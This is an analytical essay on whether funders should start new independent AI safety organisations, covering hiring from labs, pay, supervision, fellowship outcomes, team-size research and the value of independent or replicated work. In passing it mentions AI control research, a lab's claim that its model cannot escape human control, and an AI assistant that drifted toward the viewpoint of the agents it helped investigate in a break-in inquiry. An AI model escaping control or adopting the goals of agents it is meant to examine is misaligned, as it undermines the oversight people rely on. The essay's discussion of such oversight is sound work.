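Employers' hiring habits make it harder to recruit outsiders. The hiring managers whom MATS interviewed relied most on recommendations from trusted researchers who had worked with the candidate. This is sensible when a bad hire would do serious damage, but it favours people already known in AI safety, who are more likely to have other offers. MATS suggests that mentors write a standard evaluation of every fellow's judgement, speed and independence, which might help a founder with few connections hire someone less well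 known.

A new organisation might draw fewer researchers from the labs if it is in a city without one, because it could hire people who won't move to San Francisco. One participant in the discussion of METR thought Google DeepMind had made it moderately harder for others to find safety researchers, but less than it might have, because many of its staff preferred to live in London.

### When people leave a lab

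New organisations could also recruit people who already work at a lab. They had a good opportunity to do so at OpenAI. In August 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported a former researcher's claim that nearly half of the staff who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence had left the company.

Many experienced people went to another lab instead. Of the 30 Anthropic employees whom Barnes named, 21 had worked on safety teams at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and the other nine had come from universities or nonprofits. Jan Leike, who had led one of OpenAI's main safety teams, moved to Anthropic in 2024 and criticised OpenAI for putting "shiny products" ahead of safety (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*).

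Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, reportedly because they thought OpenAI was expanding its technology without enough safeguards. Anthropic has probably drawn more safety researchers away from existing labs than any nonprofit has, but it did so by becoming a lab. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, also recruited quickly for a start-up that competes with the labs. Its team of about 60 included 20 people from OpenAI whom she had hired before announcing the company in February 2025.

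These cases show that people will leave a lab for a new employer that offers ambitious work, colleagues they know and plenty of money. Most independent safety organisations can offer the first two. Barnes left OpenAI, where she was an alignment researcher, and later built METR. Still, one founder leaving is much less than the large movement of staff that some funders hope for, and nobody has published a yearly count of people moving from labs to independent organisations.

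### The shortage of supervisors

In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman conducted interviews for MATS with 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. He found that organisations often had enough money but too few senior people to supervise recruits. Each senior researcher can guide only a limited number of juniors before quality suffers, so employers look for people who can work almost alone from the start. Some larger organisations had supervisors to spare but could not hire because of internal rules on headcount.

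These are impressions from interviews, and relatively few of the interviews were about governance. But Kidd describes the same problem at the labs in his interview with The Cognitive Revolution. Managers at OpenAI may supervise 10 to 20 people, and one manager on Anthropic's alignment science team had 18. A fast-growing team has to consider whether each recruit is worth the extra management and could soon manage others.

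The rapid growth in applications from would-be mentors at MATS doesn't necessarily conflict with this, because advising a fellow for a few months, with help from a MATS research manager, is a much smaller commitment than running a team. Many of the mentors also work at labs, so they can't continue supervising a researcher they helped train once an independent organisation hires that person.

Whether a new organisation adds to the supply of supervisors depends mostly on its founder's previous job. Suppose the Anthropic manager with 18 reports left to start a group of five. Eighteen people would need a new manager, and the founder would supervise only four. If a researcher with no reports started the same group, four people would gain a supervisor and nobody would lose one. A funder that recruits only famous research leaders therefore makes the shortage worse, at least for a while.

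There is some evidence that founding an organisation turns junior researchers into supervisors. Hobbhahn was a MATS fellow before he started Apollo, and he now mentors MATS fellows. Other alumni founded Timaeus, Cadenza Labs and PRISM Eval, according to MATS. Timaeus's founder thought a similar research agenda would probably have appeared anyway, though more than a year later. The founder of Cadenza Labs thought the organisation probably wouldn't have existed without MATS.

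These are success stories that alumni chose to report. Founders who supervised people badly and then gave up would be less likely to answer the survey.

AI may change the kind of supervision that organisations need. Teichman's interviewees expected demand for junior people who mainly carry out technical tasks to fall within two to five years, as AI agents take over more of the work. Most of the technical organisations expected people who can invent new lines of research to become more valuable within two years. Kidd said that employers rarely advertise for such people because the good ones usually lead organisations already. If these predictions are right, a founder with an original idea may need fewer junior staff, and a shortage of managers will be less of an obstacle to a small organisation. But junior researchers will also find it harder to get the experience they need to become founders.

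### Pay

There is no good public comparison of what labs and independent organisations pay people for the same safety work. *Ryan Kidd's Quick takes* (Kidd, 2025) collects salaries from the tax filings of American AI safety and effective altruist nonprofits for 2019 to 2023. The filings name officers and certain employees who earn more than $100,000, so they leave out many junior staff. Labs aren't charities and don't have to publish equivalent figures.

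Offers to trainees are easier to compare. Anthropic's fellowship pays $3,850 a week, according to *Anthropic Fellows Program 2026*, while MATS paid $5,000 a month in autumn 2026, or about $1,150 a week. MATS also covered housing, meals and travel, which are worth a lot in Berkeley or London, but Anthropic's cash stipend is still more than three times as large. Anthropic also provides around $15,000 a month for computing, compared with $8,000 at MATS.

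The pay gap for top researchers is enormous. Nolan reported that some leading researchers at OpenAI could earn more than $10 million a year. OpenAI had reportedly offered retention bonuses of over $2 million and additional shares worth $20 million or more to keep people from joining Safe Superintelligence. Hobbhahn's most generous starter package would pay for five people for a year with $1.5 million. These reports concern the most sought-after AI researchers, and most safety staff presumably earn much less, but an independent organisation clearly can't outbid a lab for anyone the lab really wants.

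Anthropic's stock market listing could make it either harder or easier for new organisations to draw researchers away. Shares are worth more to employees who can easily sell them, which makes a lab job more attractive to new recruits. But employees who have already made a fortune can afford to take a pay cut or start an organisation with their own money. Most of them can't sell their shares before May 2027, so any wave of departures would probably come after that.

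### How often people move to the labs

A study by the venture capital firm SignalFire found that Anthropic still employed 80% of the people it had hired in the previous two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind and 67% at OpenAI, Nolan reported. Engineers at OpenAI were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as engineers at Anthropic were to leave for OpenAI. The same ratio between Google DeepMind and Anthropic was almost 11 to one.

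These figures cover all engineers, and safety researchers may behave differently. But they suggest that people who leave one lab often join another, so few may move to independent organisations even when turnover at the labs is high. Google DeepMind also reportedly makes some researchers wait six to 12 months, on full pay, before joining a competitor.

There are no comparable figures for independent organisations. Nine people on Barnes's list came to Anthropic from universities or nonprofits. That is as many as the average technical safety organisation employs, but they left many different employers over several years. Funders lose people too. Carlsmith described his own move in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. His former colleague Ajeya Cotra joined METR instead, so people who leave a funder don't always go to a lab.

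Independent organisations also make their staff more attractive to labs. A researcher who publishes good work at a nonprofit gains a reputation, references and experience in running experiments. If labs are as short of capable people as Kidd says, they will want to hire that researcher, even if they had not considered doing so two years earlier.

### Where fellows go

Fellowships are one of the main ways into AI safety, so where their alumni work could show whether the field is mostly training people for the labs. In a February 2026 survey of AI safety leaders, one respondent complained that most fellowships act as internship programmes for the labs. The respondent thought this was fine but the field should do more. Another critic went further and called effective altruism's work on AI safety a talent programme for Anthropic.

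Anthropic's own fellowship can fairly be described as a long job interview. More than 40% of its first group joined the company full time, and many others took safety jobs elsewhere. A lab has little reason to object if its four-month programme works this way, but philanthropists who fund similar programmes may not want to subsidise a company worth $1.5 trillion.

MATS's data on this question are confusing. Its analysis of a survey from the third quarter of 2025 has a column headed "frontier lab", with rates from 50% to 100% for different groups of alumni and 81% for all 106 respondents combined. But the analysis also lists 95% of respondents as working at AI safety organisations, so at least three quarters would have to be in both categories. According to the takeaways below the table, 50% to 80% or more of respondents worked at AI safety nonprofits or companies. MATS doesn't define "frontier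 lab" there, and the column may contain a mistake or count something other than current employers.

The earlier survey makes 81% look even less likely. Only about half of the 72 alumni who responded in 2024 had jobs or internships in alignment. Even if all of them had worked at labs, the share would have been far below 81%. Some alumni have surely joined labs since then, but only a very large shift would explain the difference.

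According to MATS, only one of the 72 respondents in 2024 (1.4%) reported working on making AI more capable. Two more alumni reported this after MATS had compiled its statistics. Two of the three worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of text, and one of those two also worked on alignment.

The share of MATS alumni working in AI safety or security (80%) can't show whether the complaint about internships is right, because it counts a safety researcher at OpenAI the same as one at Redwood.

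The best independent evidence comes from *Where do AI safety fellows go?*, in which Clay examined 647 profiles of people from nine fellowships, including MATS and the Centre for the Governance of AI. He found that about 80% were still working in AI safety and that most of those, and therefore more than 40% of all the fellows, were at nonprofits. In reply to a reader's question, he estimated that about 30 people, or 4.5%, worked at a lab but not on its safety teams.

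The sample is biased because Clay found only people who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn. Someone who has left the field may no longer mention it, which would make the 80% too high. Clay thought the sample covered a third to a half of all alumni. He found 218 profiles from MATS, which reports 446 fellows. He also produced the employment figures quickly, with AI tools and his own judgement about what counted as safety work.

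Still, Clay's results count against the claim that fellowships in general mainly supply the labs. They don't show whether MATS does, because he didn't publish employers separately for each fellowship and MATS accounts for only a third of his profiles. They also don't show what fellows would have done otherwise. A MATS fellow who joins Anthropic might have gone there anyway, and one who joins a nonprofit might have turned down a lab. Clay called this missing comparison the "Golden Egg" and asked for help finding it.

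### How quickly labs could win people back

Suppose a new organisation hires ten people. Four would otherwise have joined labs to work on safety, three leave other independent safety organisations, and three are new to the field. Displacement is 70%, because seven of the ten would otherwise have worked on safety elsewhere, and the labs have four fewer people than they would have had.

Now suppose that 15% of the remaining staff leave for labs each year and the organisation doesn't replace them. After three years it has 10 × 0.85³ ≈ 6.1 people left, and the other 3.9 are at labs. The labs have gained back almost as many people as they lost. If everyone is equally likely to leave, only about 1.5 of the 3.9 were originally going to a lab. The labs wouldn't otherwise have hired the other 2.3, at least not so soon.

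More generally, let a be the fraction of the staff who would otherwise have joined labs, and q the fraction who leave for labs each year. The labs are back to the number they would have had after

t = ln(1 − a) / ln(1 − q)

years. The size of the organisation doesn't matter. The table gives this break-even time for several values:

| Staff originally bound for labs | 5% leave each year | 10% leave each year | 15% leave each year | 30% leave each year |
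|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.4 years | 2.1 years | 1.4 years | 0.6 years |
| 40% | 10.0 years | 4.8 years | 3.1 years | 1.4 years |
| 60% | 17.9 years | 8.7 years | 5.6 years | 2.6 years |

Based on SignalFire's figures, 15% seems a reasonable guess for total departures at some AI companies, but it may be too high for moves from a nonprofit to a lab. Some people leave to study, start a family or join another nonprofit. People who chose a nonprofit over a lab may also be unusually committed to independence. If the rate were 5%, the effect on the labs would last for ten years, which is longer than many people in the field expect AI to take to transform the world.

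**Replacing people who leave.** Most organisations would try to stay at ten people. With 15% turnover they need 1.5 new people a year, and if these come from the same sources as the original staff, 0.6 of them would otherwise have joined labs. The labs therefore gain 1.5 people and lose 0.6, a net gain of 0.9 a year. This makes up for their initial loss after about 4.4 years, and they keep gaining after that. A successful organisation with high turnover could end up training researchers for the labs, contrary to its funder's aim.

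**The model also assumes that the labs leave the four jobs empty.** If they fill two of them with people from outside the field, they are only two people short, and 15% turnover makes up the difference in 1.4 years. If they fill all four this way, the new organisation doesn't reduce the number of people at labs, and the field grows by seven people instead of three. Hobbhahn thought that labs could probably hire anyone they wanted, but Kidd has heard from hiring managers that suitable people are very hard to find. Labs can probably fill some of the jobs, perhaps with less experienced people.

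**The effect on the whole field.** Suppose 20 of these organisations employ 200 staff in all, and the field starts with Olson's 373 people at the labs and McAleese's 555 elsewhere. Without the new organisations, 80 of the 200 would join labs, raising the labs' share of technical staff to 45%. With them, the share is 35% at first but rises to 42% after three years of 15% turnover without replacement. By then most of the initial effect has disappeared, and what remains comes mainly from the 60 people who were new to the field.

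A temporary effect can still be worth paying for. Over those three years, each ten-person organisation gets about 26 person-years of work, counting departures at the end of each year. About ten of those person-years come from people who would otherwise have been working at a lab. If outside researchers are especially useful in the next few years, it may not matter much that some of them later join Anthropic. They might bring independent thinking with them, though they could equally adopt their new colleagues' views.

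### Data that would settle the question

Funders could easily collect most of the missing data. They could ask each new employee of a grantee, in confidence, what other offers they had and what they would have done without the job. The best time to ask would be the first month, before people have had time to reinterpret their decision. Grantees could also report how many people leave each year and what kind of employer they join. Labs would have to disclose whether they had filled the jobs that candidates turned down, and they have little reason to do so.

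One organisation would provide too few people. If four out of ten employees said they would otherwise have gone to a lab, the true rate for similar organisations could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 70%. With 200 employees from 20 organisations, the margin of error would be around seven percentage points. Only a large funder such as Coefficient Giving has enough grantees to collect that many answers quickly, though several smaller funders could ask the same questions and pool the answers.

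People's accounts of what they would have done are also unreliable. A funder could check them by following the founders and prospective staff of projects that narrowly missed a grant. If most of those people were at labs a year later, new organisations are probably drawing researchers away from the labs. If most had stayed in ordinary technology jobs, the main effect of a seed grant is to bring new people into AI safety.

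## Does dividing the field produce better or more varied research?

Another reason to fund a new organisation, besides attracting researchers, is that it might do better or different research than an established one would with the same money. Claims about quality and variety need separate evidence, because a field can have either without the other. Ten excellent small groups, for example, could all be pursuing the same idea.

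### Team size and disruptive papers

Nobody seems to have tested whether small AI safety organisations do better research than large ones, so the evidence comes from science in general. The most influential study is *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (Wu, Wang and Evans, *Nature*, 2019). It analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014 to determine whether each one replaced earlier work or built on it.

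Their measure, the disruption index, depends on how later papers cite a paper F and its references. N_F is the number of later papers that cite F but none of its references, N_B the number that cite both, and N_R the number that cite the references but not F. The index is

D = (N_F − N_B) / (N_F + N_B + N_R)

It is 1 if everyone who cites F ignores its sources, and −1 if everyone cites them together.

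*Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, a 2017 draft of the study, reports that single authors were as likely as five-person teams to write a paper among the 5% most cited, but 72% more likely to write one among the 5% most disruptive. Small teams also drew on older and less popular ideas, and waited longer for recognition. About two thirds of the effect remained when Wu and colleagues compared papers by the same scientist, written in teams of different sizes and on different topics, so the effect is not only due to unusual people preferring to work alone.

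A serious weakness of the measure is that it depends on the length of the reference list. If 100 later papers cite F but none of its references, 60 cite F and at least one of its references, and 240 cite only the references, the index is (100 − 60)/400 = 0.1. If F had a longer reference list, more of the 160 papers that cite it would happen to cite something on the list, say 90, and so would more of the other papers, say 640. The index would then be (70 − 90)/800 = −0.025, although F would have contributed just as much to science.

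Larger teams do cite more references, and everyone's reference lists have grown. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, discussed a contrast that other researchers had drawn between Watson and Crick's paper on DNA, which has two authors, six references and an index of 0.96, and the 2001 paper on the human genome, which has more than 200 authors, 452 references and an index slightly below zero. When Petersen and colleagues analysed 7.8 million articles and allowed for differences in the length of reference lists, the effect of team size on the index was tiny, and became positive for teams of eight or more. They also criticised the use of percentiles, which make very small differences in the index look large.

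Lin, Li and Wu (2025) defended the original finding in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*. They reproduced the positive effect of team size on disruption, but attributed it to counting only the first five years of citations. When they counted ten years or more, small teams again scored higher on the index.

The argument resumed in October 2026 with Huang and Xie's *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*. They randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until the lists were as short as those of single authors. Larger teams then scored higher, whether Huang and Xie counted two years of citations or thirty. They also proposed a new index, which compares a paper with one of its references at a time and averages the results. It rises from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. For a randomly chosen pair of papers, one prize-winning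 or otherwise celebrated and one ordinary, the new index ranks the celebrated paper higher at least 94% of the time, compared with 26% to 79% for the old index, depending on the prize.

That test is less convincing than it looks, because the new index gives high scores to almost any paper that is cited much more than its sources. For example, when a reference has 500 citations, a paper with 5,000 must score at least 0.8 against it, while a paper with 50 must score between −0.1 and 0.09. Celebrated papers have many citations, as do larger teams' papers on average, so the new index may partly measure popularity.

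Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) made a similar objection in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*. Of 511 Nobel Prize-winning papers, 107 had negative scores on the old index, which means they mostly developed earlier work. All but one of those had positive scores on the new index. Lin and colleagues also compared papers with equally long reference lists and found that teams were more likely than single authors to produce strongly developmental work. This is good evidence about what large teams do, but it doesn't quite establish that small teams are more disruptive.

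Small teams may therefore be somewhat more disruptive than large ones, somewhat less, or about the same, depending on the index. Any advantage is too uncertain for a funder to spend much on it.

### Whether larger grants produce more

Studies of grant size are closer to a funder's problem. Fortin and Currie (2013), in *Big Science vs. Little Science*, followed 374 Canadian university researchers in animal biology, chemistry and ecology. They assumed that a researcher's impact I depends on funding F according to

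I = aF^b

where a and b are constants. If b is less than 1, doubling a grant less than doubles the impact, and two researchers with one grant each should achieve more than one researcher with both.

Doubling a researcher's funding was associated with only 32% more papers in animal biology (scaling exponent b = 0.40) and 79% more in chemistry (b = 0.84). Funding explained at most 28% of the variation between researchers on any measure. Fortin and Currie calculated that two small grants would yield 20% more highly cited articles than one grant twice the size.

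The result is weaker for researchers who already had a reasonable grant. Above very roughly $16,000 to $25,000 a year, b for the number of papers was 0.98 in animal biology and 1.12 in chemistry, and neither was clearly different from 1. In those two fields, the number of papers therefore seems to have risen roughly in proportion to funding. The case for small grants is stronger when output is measured by highly cited articles, for which b was between 0.22 and 0.43.

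Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen (2019), in *Concentration or dispersal of research funding?*, reviewed 92 papers. Nineteen compared grant size with results, and 17 of those found no benefit from larger grants, a negative effect, or benefits that shrank or stopped above some size. The other two found a positive effect but didn't test whether it diminished. In one group of American medical labs, output rose only modestly above about $250,000 to $300,000 in funding and fell above about $750,000, while in another set of grants, returns began to diminish only at around $4.5 million.

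Very small grants did badly too. Several studies in the review favoured groups of about five to eight people. Most of the literature was North American, nearly half covered medicine, and ten of the 24 studies of funding and performance did not control for other differences between researchers.

Researchers have more recently studied new ideas as well as citations. In *The effectiveness of Japanese public funding to generate emerging topics*, Ohniwa, Takeyasu and Hibino (2023) examined 182,810 grants in the life sciences and medicine and counted how often researchers published on subjects that were growing unusually fast. Researchers with larger grants did so more often, but the smallest grants, under 5 million yen a year, produced the most such publications per yen.

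Other findings are less favourable to small grants. *Publication Outcome of Public Funding in Science*, a study of very successful researchers, found that splitting the same total into more grants was associated with more articles but lower average quality. According to Times Higher Education's *Chasing big bang for bucks might be poor use of cash* (2015), a study of nearly 400 heads of British biology groups also found diminishing returns, but larger groups still produced more papers (a correlation of 0.43).

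Nearly all of this evidence is correlational. Good Science Project's *Should We Limit the Number of Grants Per Researcher?* made that criticism when the US National Institutes of Health proposed a cap of perhaps two to four grants per researcher. It recommended an experiment in which randomly chosen proposals would go through a process that favoured new investigators. It also noted that papers and citations are poor measures of progress against a disease. They are at least as poor a measure of whether AI has become safer.

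### How far this applies to AI safety

The biggest difficulty is that a team in these studies is usually a list of authors or a professor's lab, while a new AI safety organisation is an employer. A lab with thousands of staff can publish a paper with three authors, fewer than a nonprofit of nine that lists its whole staff on every paper. One large employer can also contain several small teams, as Resolution plans to. If small teams are more inventive, that is a reason to organise research in small teams, but each team doesn't need to be a separate organisation.

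The team-size result may also not apply to most technical AI safety research, which falls within engineering and computing. In the 2017 draft, these fields were the only consistent exceptions to the rule that small teams are more disruptive. The exception may come from missing papers, because the data covered journals and researchers in these fields publish mainly at conferences.

In the draft, Wu and colleagues also found that among papers that acknowledged money from major government agencies, small teams were no more disruptive than large ones. They suggested that reviewers might prefer cautious proposals, that applicants might anticipate this, or that a funded team might feel bound by its plan. This should worry anyone making seed grants, because an AI safety founder who has to satisfy Coefficient Giving is in a similar position. General support, which lets a group change its plans, might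 preserve more of a small team's advantage than a grant for a particular project.

The Canadian and Japanese grants didn't pay the lead researcher's salary, because a university already did, but a new nonprofit has to pay its founders, rent an office and buy computing before it produces anything. It may therefore achieve very little with its first few hundred thousand dollars and a lot with the next few hundred thousand. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* describes the same problem with telescopes and particle accelerators, which no small grant can buy.

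Technical safety organisations average about nine staff, already close to the five to eight people that several studies support, and more than half have five or fewer. Even if all these studies applied perfectly, they would give funders little reason to divide the field further, but some reason to be careful with very large grants.

### Counting independent bets

Dividing the field could make research more varied even if small groups do no better work than large ones. James Evans, who co-wrote the 2019 study, told funders to support "a bunch of smaller and largely disconnected efforts", according to UChicago News' *Bigger teams aren’t always better in science and tech*. Fortin and Currie similarly described each grant recipient as an experiment. Both arguments depend on the efforts being fairly independent, because more groups don't help much if they all make the same mistake.

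Suppose n groups each estimate how well an approach to alignment will work. Their errors all have variance σ², and r is the correlation between any two groups' errors. The variance of the error in their average estimate is

σ²(1 + (n − 1)r) / n

With m completely independent groups it would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent groups that would be equally reliable:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

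If r is 0.8, ten groups are worth 10/8.2 ≈ 1.2 independent ones. The table gives m for other cases.

| Number of groups | r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 50 | 50 | 4.6 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| No limit on number | no limit | 5 | 2 | 1.25 |

m can't exceed 1/r, however many groups there are, so ten groups with a correlation of 0.5 are more reliable together than a thousand with a correlation of 0.8. Once a field has ten groups, a funder who wants better collective judgement should care more about making the next group different than about adding several similar ones.

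The formula is too pessimistic if one success is enough. Say that ten approaches each have a 10% chance of solving an important problem. If they are independent, the chance that at least one works is 65%. This is the arithmetic of the unilateralist's curse, except that now it helps. If there is instead an 80% chance that all ten share the same fate, and otherwise they are independent, the correlation between any two is 0.8 and the chance of at least one success is

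0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.65 ≈ 21%

That is about twice the chance with one approach, and about the same as with 2.2 independent approaches. Adding similar groups still raises the chance, but by much less than adding the same number of independent groups would.

Adding a second group whose errors are independent can still make the combined judgement less accurate if that group is much less reliable. If its errors have four times the variance of the first group's, giving the two equal weight is worse than relying on the first alone. A funder can give the weaker group less weight, but only if it can tell which one is weaker, which is hard with new founders who have no track record.

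### What makes groups alike

Nobody has measured r for AI safety organisations. Measuring it would be difficult because we don't yet know which approaches to alignment will work, so we can't calculate anyone's errors. We still have several reasons to expect a high correlation.

Through active grantmaking, a funder can start several organisations based on the same few people's idea of what the field lacks. An open call gives founders more freedom, but they still have a reason to propose what the funder already likes.

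Fellows in training programmes learn which problems are worth studying from their mentors, many of whom work at labs. Some fellows go on to found independent organisations, and they can think rather like lab researchers even if their organisations receive no lab funding.

Groups in a shared office such as Constellation can correct one another's mistakes in casual conversation, which should make each group more accurate. But they can also come to share mistakes that none of them notices.

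**AI models** are a newer source of similarity between groups. Researchers increasingly rely on a few companies' models to read transcripts, write code and suggest experiments. The investigators of the Hugging Face break-in found that their AI assistant tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. Several groups that used the same assistant might all make that mistake, even if they had different funders and worked in different countries.

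The recent wave of new organisations doesn't look especially varied. *A genealogy of AI safety* (2026), a dataset of 323 events in the field's history, records 24 organisations founded in 2024, the most in any year, though 2024 may not be the true peak because the compiler searched recent years more thoroughly. At least six groups in that wave specialised in interpretability: Goodfire, Transluce, Guide Labs, Tilde, Simplex and Decode Research. They may well use different methods, but they clearly haven't given the field six new directions.

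Overviews of the field could help founders find neglected problems, but they have biases. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, which catalogues research agendas and the resulting papers, mostly covers work that is easy to write up as papers. Coefficient Giving paid for the review, but that alone is no reason to think it is slanted.

### Who writes safety papers

*How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026) has the best data on variety. It used an AI model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 by three leading machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS), based on their titles and abstracts. The model classified 2,328 of them as AI safety papers, and their share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, not counting that year's NeurIPS.

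The safety papers cover 17 topics very unevenly:

| Topic | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 28% |
| Alignment training | 457 | 20% |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | 13% |
| Red-teaming | 286 | 12% |
| Safeguards | 199 | 9% |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | 7% |
| The other eleven topics together | 267 | 11% |

The sum of squared shares, used earlier to measure the concentration of funders, is 0.16 for the papers' topics, about what it would be if the papers were split equally among six topics. Only nine papers are on AI control, and five are on model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave.

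The authors then searched the full texts for a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders, and had an AI model check each match. Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, was credited in 120 papers. The next most credited philanthropic funders were the Long-Term Future Fund, with ten, and the Future of Life Institute, with eight.

The 12-to-one ratio fits the other evidence that one funder dominates philanthropic support for AI safety. But it probably isn't a precise measure of influence, because academics routinely thank the funder of a particular project, while a nonprofit with general support may not thank its donors in every paper. The 120 papers are only 5% of the total, so most safety research at these conferences doesn't appear to depend on Open Philanthropy.

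Most AI safety research has no visible connection to the organised field. Of the 954 safety papers from 2026 with retrievable full text, only 150 (16%) were linked to a safety organisation or funder on the list, compared with five of nine in 2019. The organised field is publishing more each year, but other researchers have increased their output much faster.

There are three main problems with the 16%:

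- The search missed some connections. The authors estimate that it missed about 10% of affiliations. Correcting for that would raise the share only to about 17%, but the list itself may also omit relevant groups.
- The classifier may have counted too many papers as safety. The authors published its reasoning for each paper but no error rate. If it wrongly included just 1% of the roughly 53,500 other papers, that would be about 535 papers, or 23% of its safety total. Most of those would have no connection to a safety organisation, so they would make outsiders look more important than they are.
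- Conferences are only part of the field. Safety organisations publish many of their results as reports, blog posts and preprints, which the study leaves out. This probably explains much of the apparent neglect of AI control.

But these errors would have to be very large for the organised field to have produced most of the papers. Emerging Technology Observatory's *Still a drop in the bucket*, which used a different dataset, also found that the largest producers of safety research were Google and two universities, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford.

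Academics outside the organised AI safety field have different funders and colleagues, so their judgements are probably less correlated with those of people at Constellation or MATS. A funder who wants independent judgement could support some of these academics instead of creating another nonprofit. But they mostly publish on topics that suit machine-learning conferences, so new organisations probably add more variety when they work on something like AI control, which has few conference papers, than when they work on interpretability.

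Labs also take part in research led by others. In the study, Google DeepMind led 42 of the safety papers, and its staff co-wrote another 65. Their involvement gave those 65 papers experienced collaborators and perhaps better access to models, but it also gave one lab some influence over research it didn't lead.

### Many policy groups with similar views

Leicht argued in 2025 that AI safety policy had enough organisations but too little variety among them. He imagined a field spread across the political spectrum, with some groups clearly on the left, some on the right, and others tied to particular causes such as labour or national security. He thought the typical safety group instead resembled other safety groups more than it resembled anyone else.

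He traced this to the field's early success. A few funders chose which organisations to start, a few talent programmes supplied the staff, and leaders deferred a good deal to one another. When an organisation worked well, others copied it in a new country or institution. He thought this strategy had been sensible when hardly anyone else took advanced AI seriously.

Groups have also copied one another's methods. Many of them do policy research, publicise it, present the views of leading scientists and lobby for particular laws. These activities can undermine each other. When an organisation campaigns for a controversial bill, it makes it harder for its scientists to be trusted by politicians as neutral experts. And because its researchers need to look impartial, its campaigners may tone down a message that would have mobilised the public.

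The similarity makes it dangerous for any one group to take a political risk. Leicht gave the example of SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that some groups backed wholeheartedly. After it failed, most safety organisations suffered from the backlash. He wanted different groups to take different political risks. An alliance with trade unions over job losses might put off officials who care about security, while an early alliance with Donald Trump's movement might have ended badly if he had lost in 2024.

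He therefore recommended that groups specialise, stay silent on most issues outside their specialism, and disagree publicly when their views differ. He also thought specialising could help groups raise money, since one clearly focused on labour or security can apply to funders who would never support a general AI safety organisation. Humanity AI's grants are an example.

He bases his argument on his own observation of the field and gives no count of positions or policies. Similar groups may also agree because they have looked at the same evidence and reached the right conclusion. If nearly every group favours independent audits, that may be because audits are a good idea. A united front is useful too when a legislature is about to vote, because opponents can exploit disagreements.

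Bold political bets are safe for the rest of the field only if outsiders already believe the groups are separate. If a union-backed group and a conservative one both depend on Coefficient Giving, a hostile journalist can still present them as one operation. New policy groups would therefore need different donors as well as different politics. Otherwise they could increase the risk Leicht wants to reduce.

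### Duplication and replication

When a field has many groups, some will repeat each other's work. This is useful if the first group may be wrong and the second can find out, but it is a waste if the second group learns only what it could have read in the first group's paper.

Suppose that 30% of the hypotheses in some area are true. An experiment confirms 80% of the true ones, but also 20% of the false ones. A hypothesis that passes one experiment is true with probability

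0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 63%

If a second, independent experiment also confirms it, the probability rises to 87%. But the probability stays at 63% if the second group uses the same flawed test and gets the same answer for the same reason, and the repeat only adds false confidence. So r matters here too. The best group to repeat an experiment is one with different methods and no reason to want the same answer.

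The dispute over team size is a good example of useful replication. In 2019 the original authors checked their result against 13 other factors, including the field, the time period and self-citation, and it held. They didn't check the length of the reference list. Rivals reproduced the result and then investigated what might have caused it, and the original team did the same with the rivals' result. Both sides now know much more about the index, although they still disagree about team size.

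Some important claims in AI safety deserve this treatment. Governments and the public may rely on a lab's statement that its model can't escape human control, and the lab has an obvious interest in the answer. OpenAI's first explanation of the Hugging Face break-in seemed reasonable until three outsiders examined the evidence. For claims like these, a second or third evaluator is worth paying for even if it asks the same questions. Kidd's wish for twice as many organisations like METR and Apollo therefore makes sense, provided the new ones don't simply run the same tests. There may be a practical limit, since every evaluator needs time from a lab's staff and might leave less for the others.

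Extending other people's work can be as valuable as checking it. Good Science Project pointed out that Alexander Fleming's discovery of penicillin would have remained an academic curiosity if Howard Florey and others hadn't spent years testing it and learning to manufacture it. A team that makes an existing AI control method work reliably on real software may do more for safety than one with an entirely new idea. Funding such a team may still be a good use of money, even though its work adds no variety.

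Much replication doesn't need a new organisation, though. If the code is public and anyone can download the model, one researcher may be able to repeat the experiment in a few weeks. Hobbhahn's idea that new groups could begin with replications makes sense as training. But if replication is the main purpose, a funder could pay a fellow or an academic to do it for far less than one of his starter packages.
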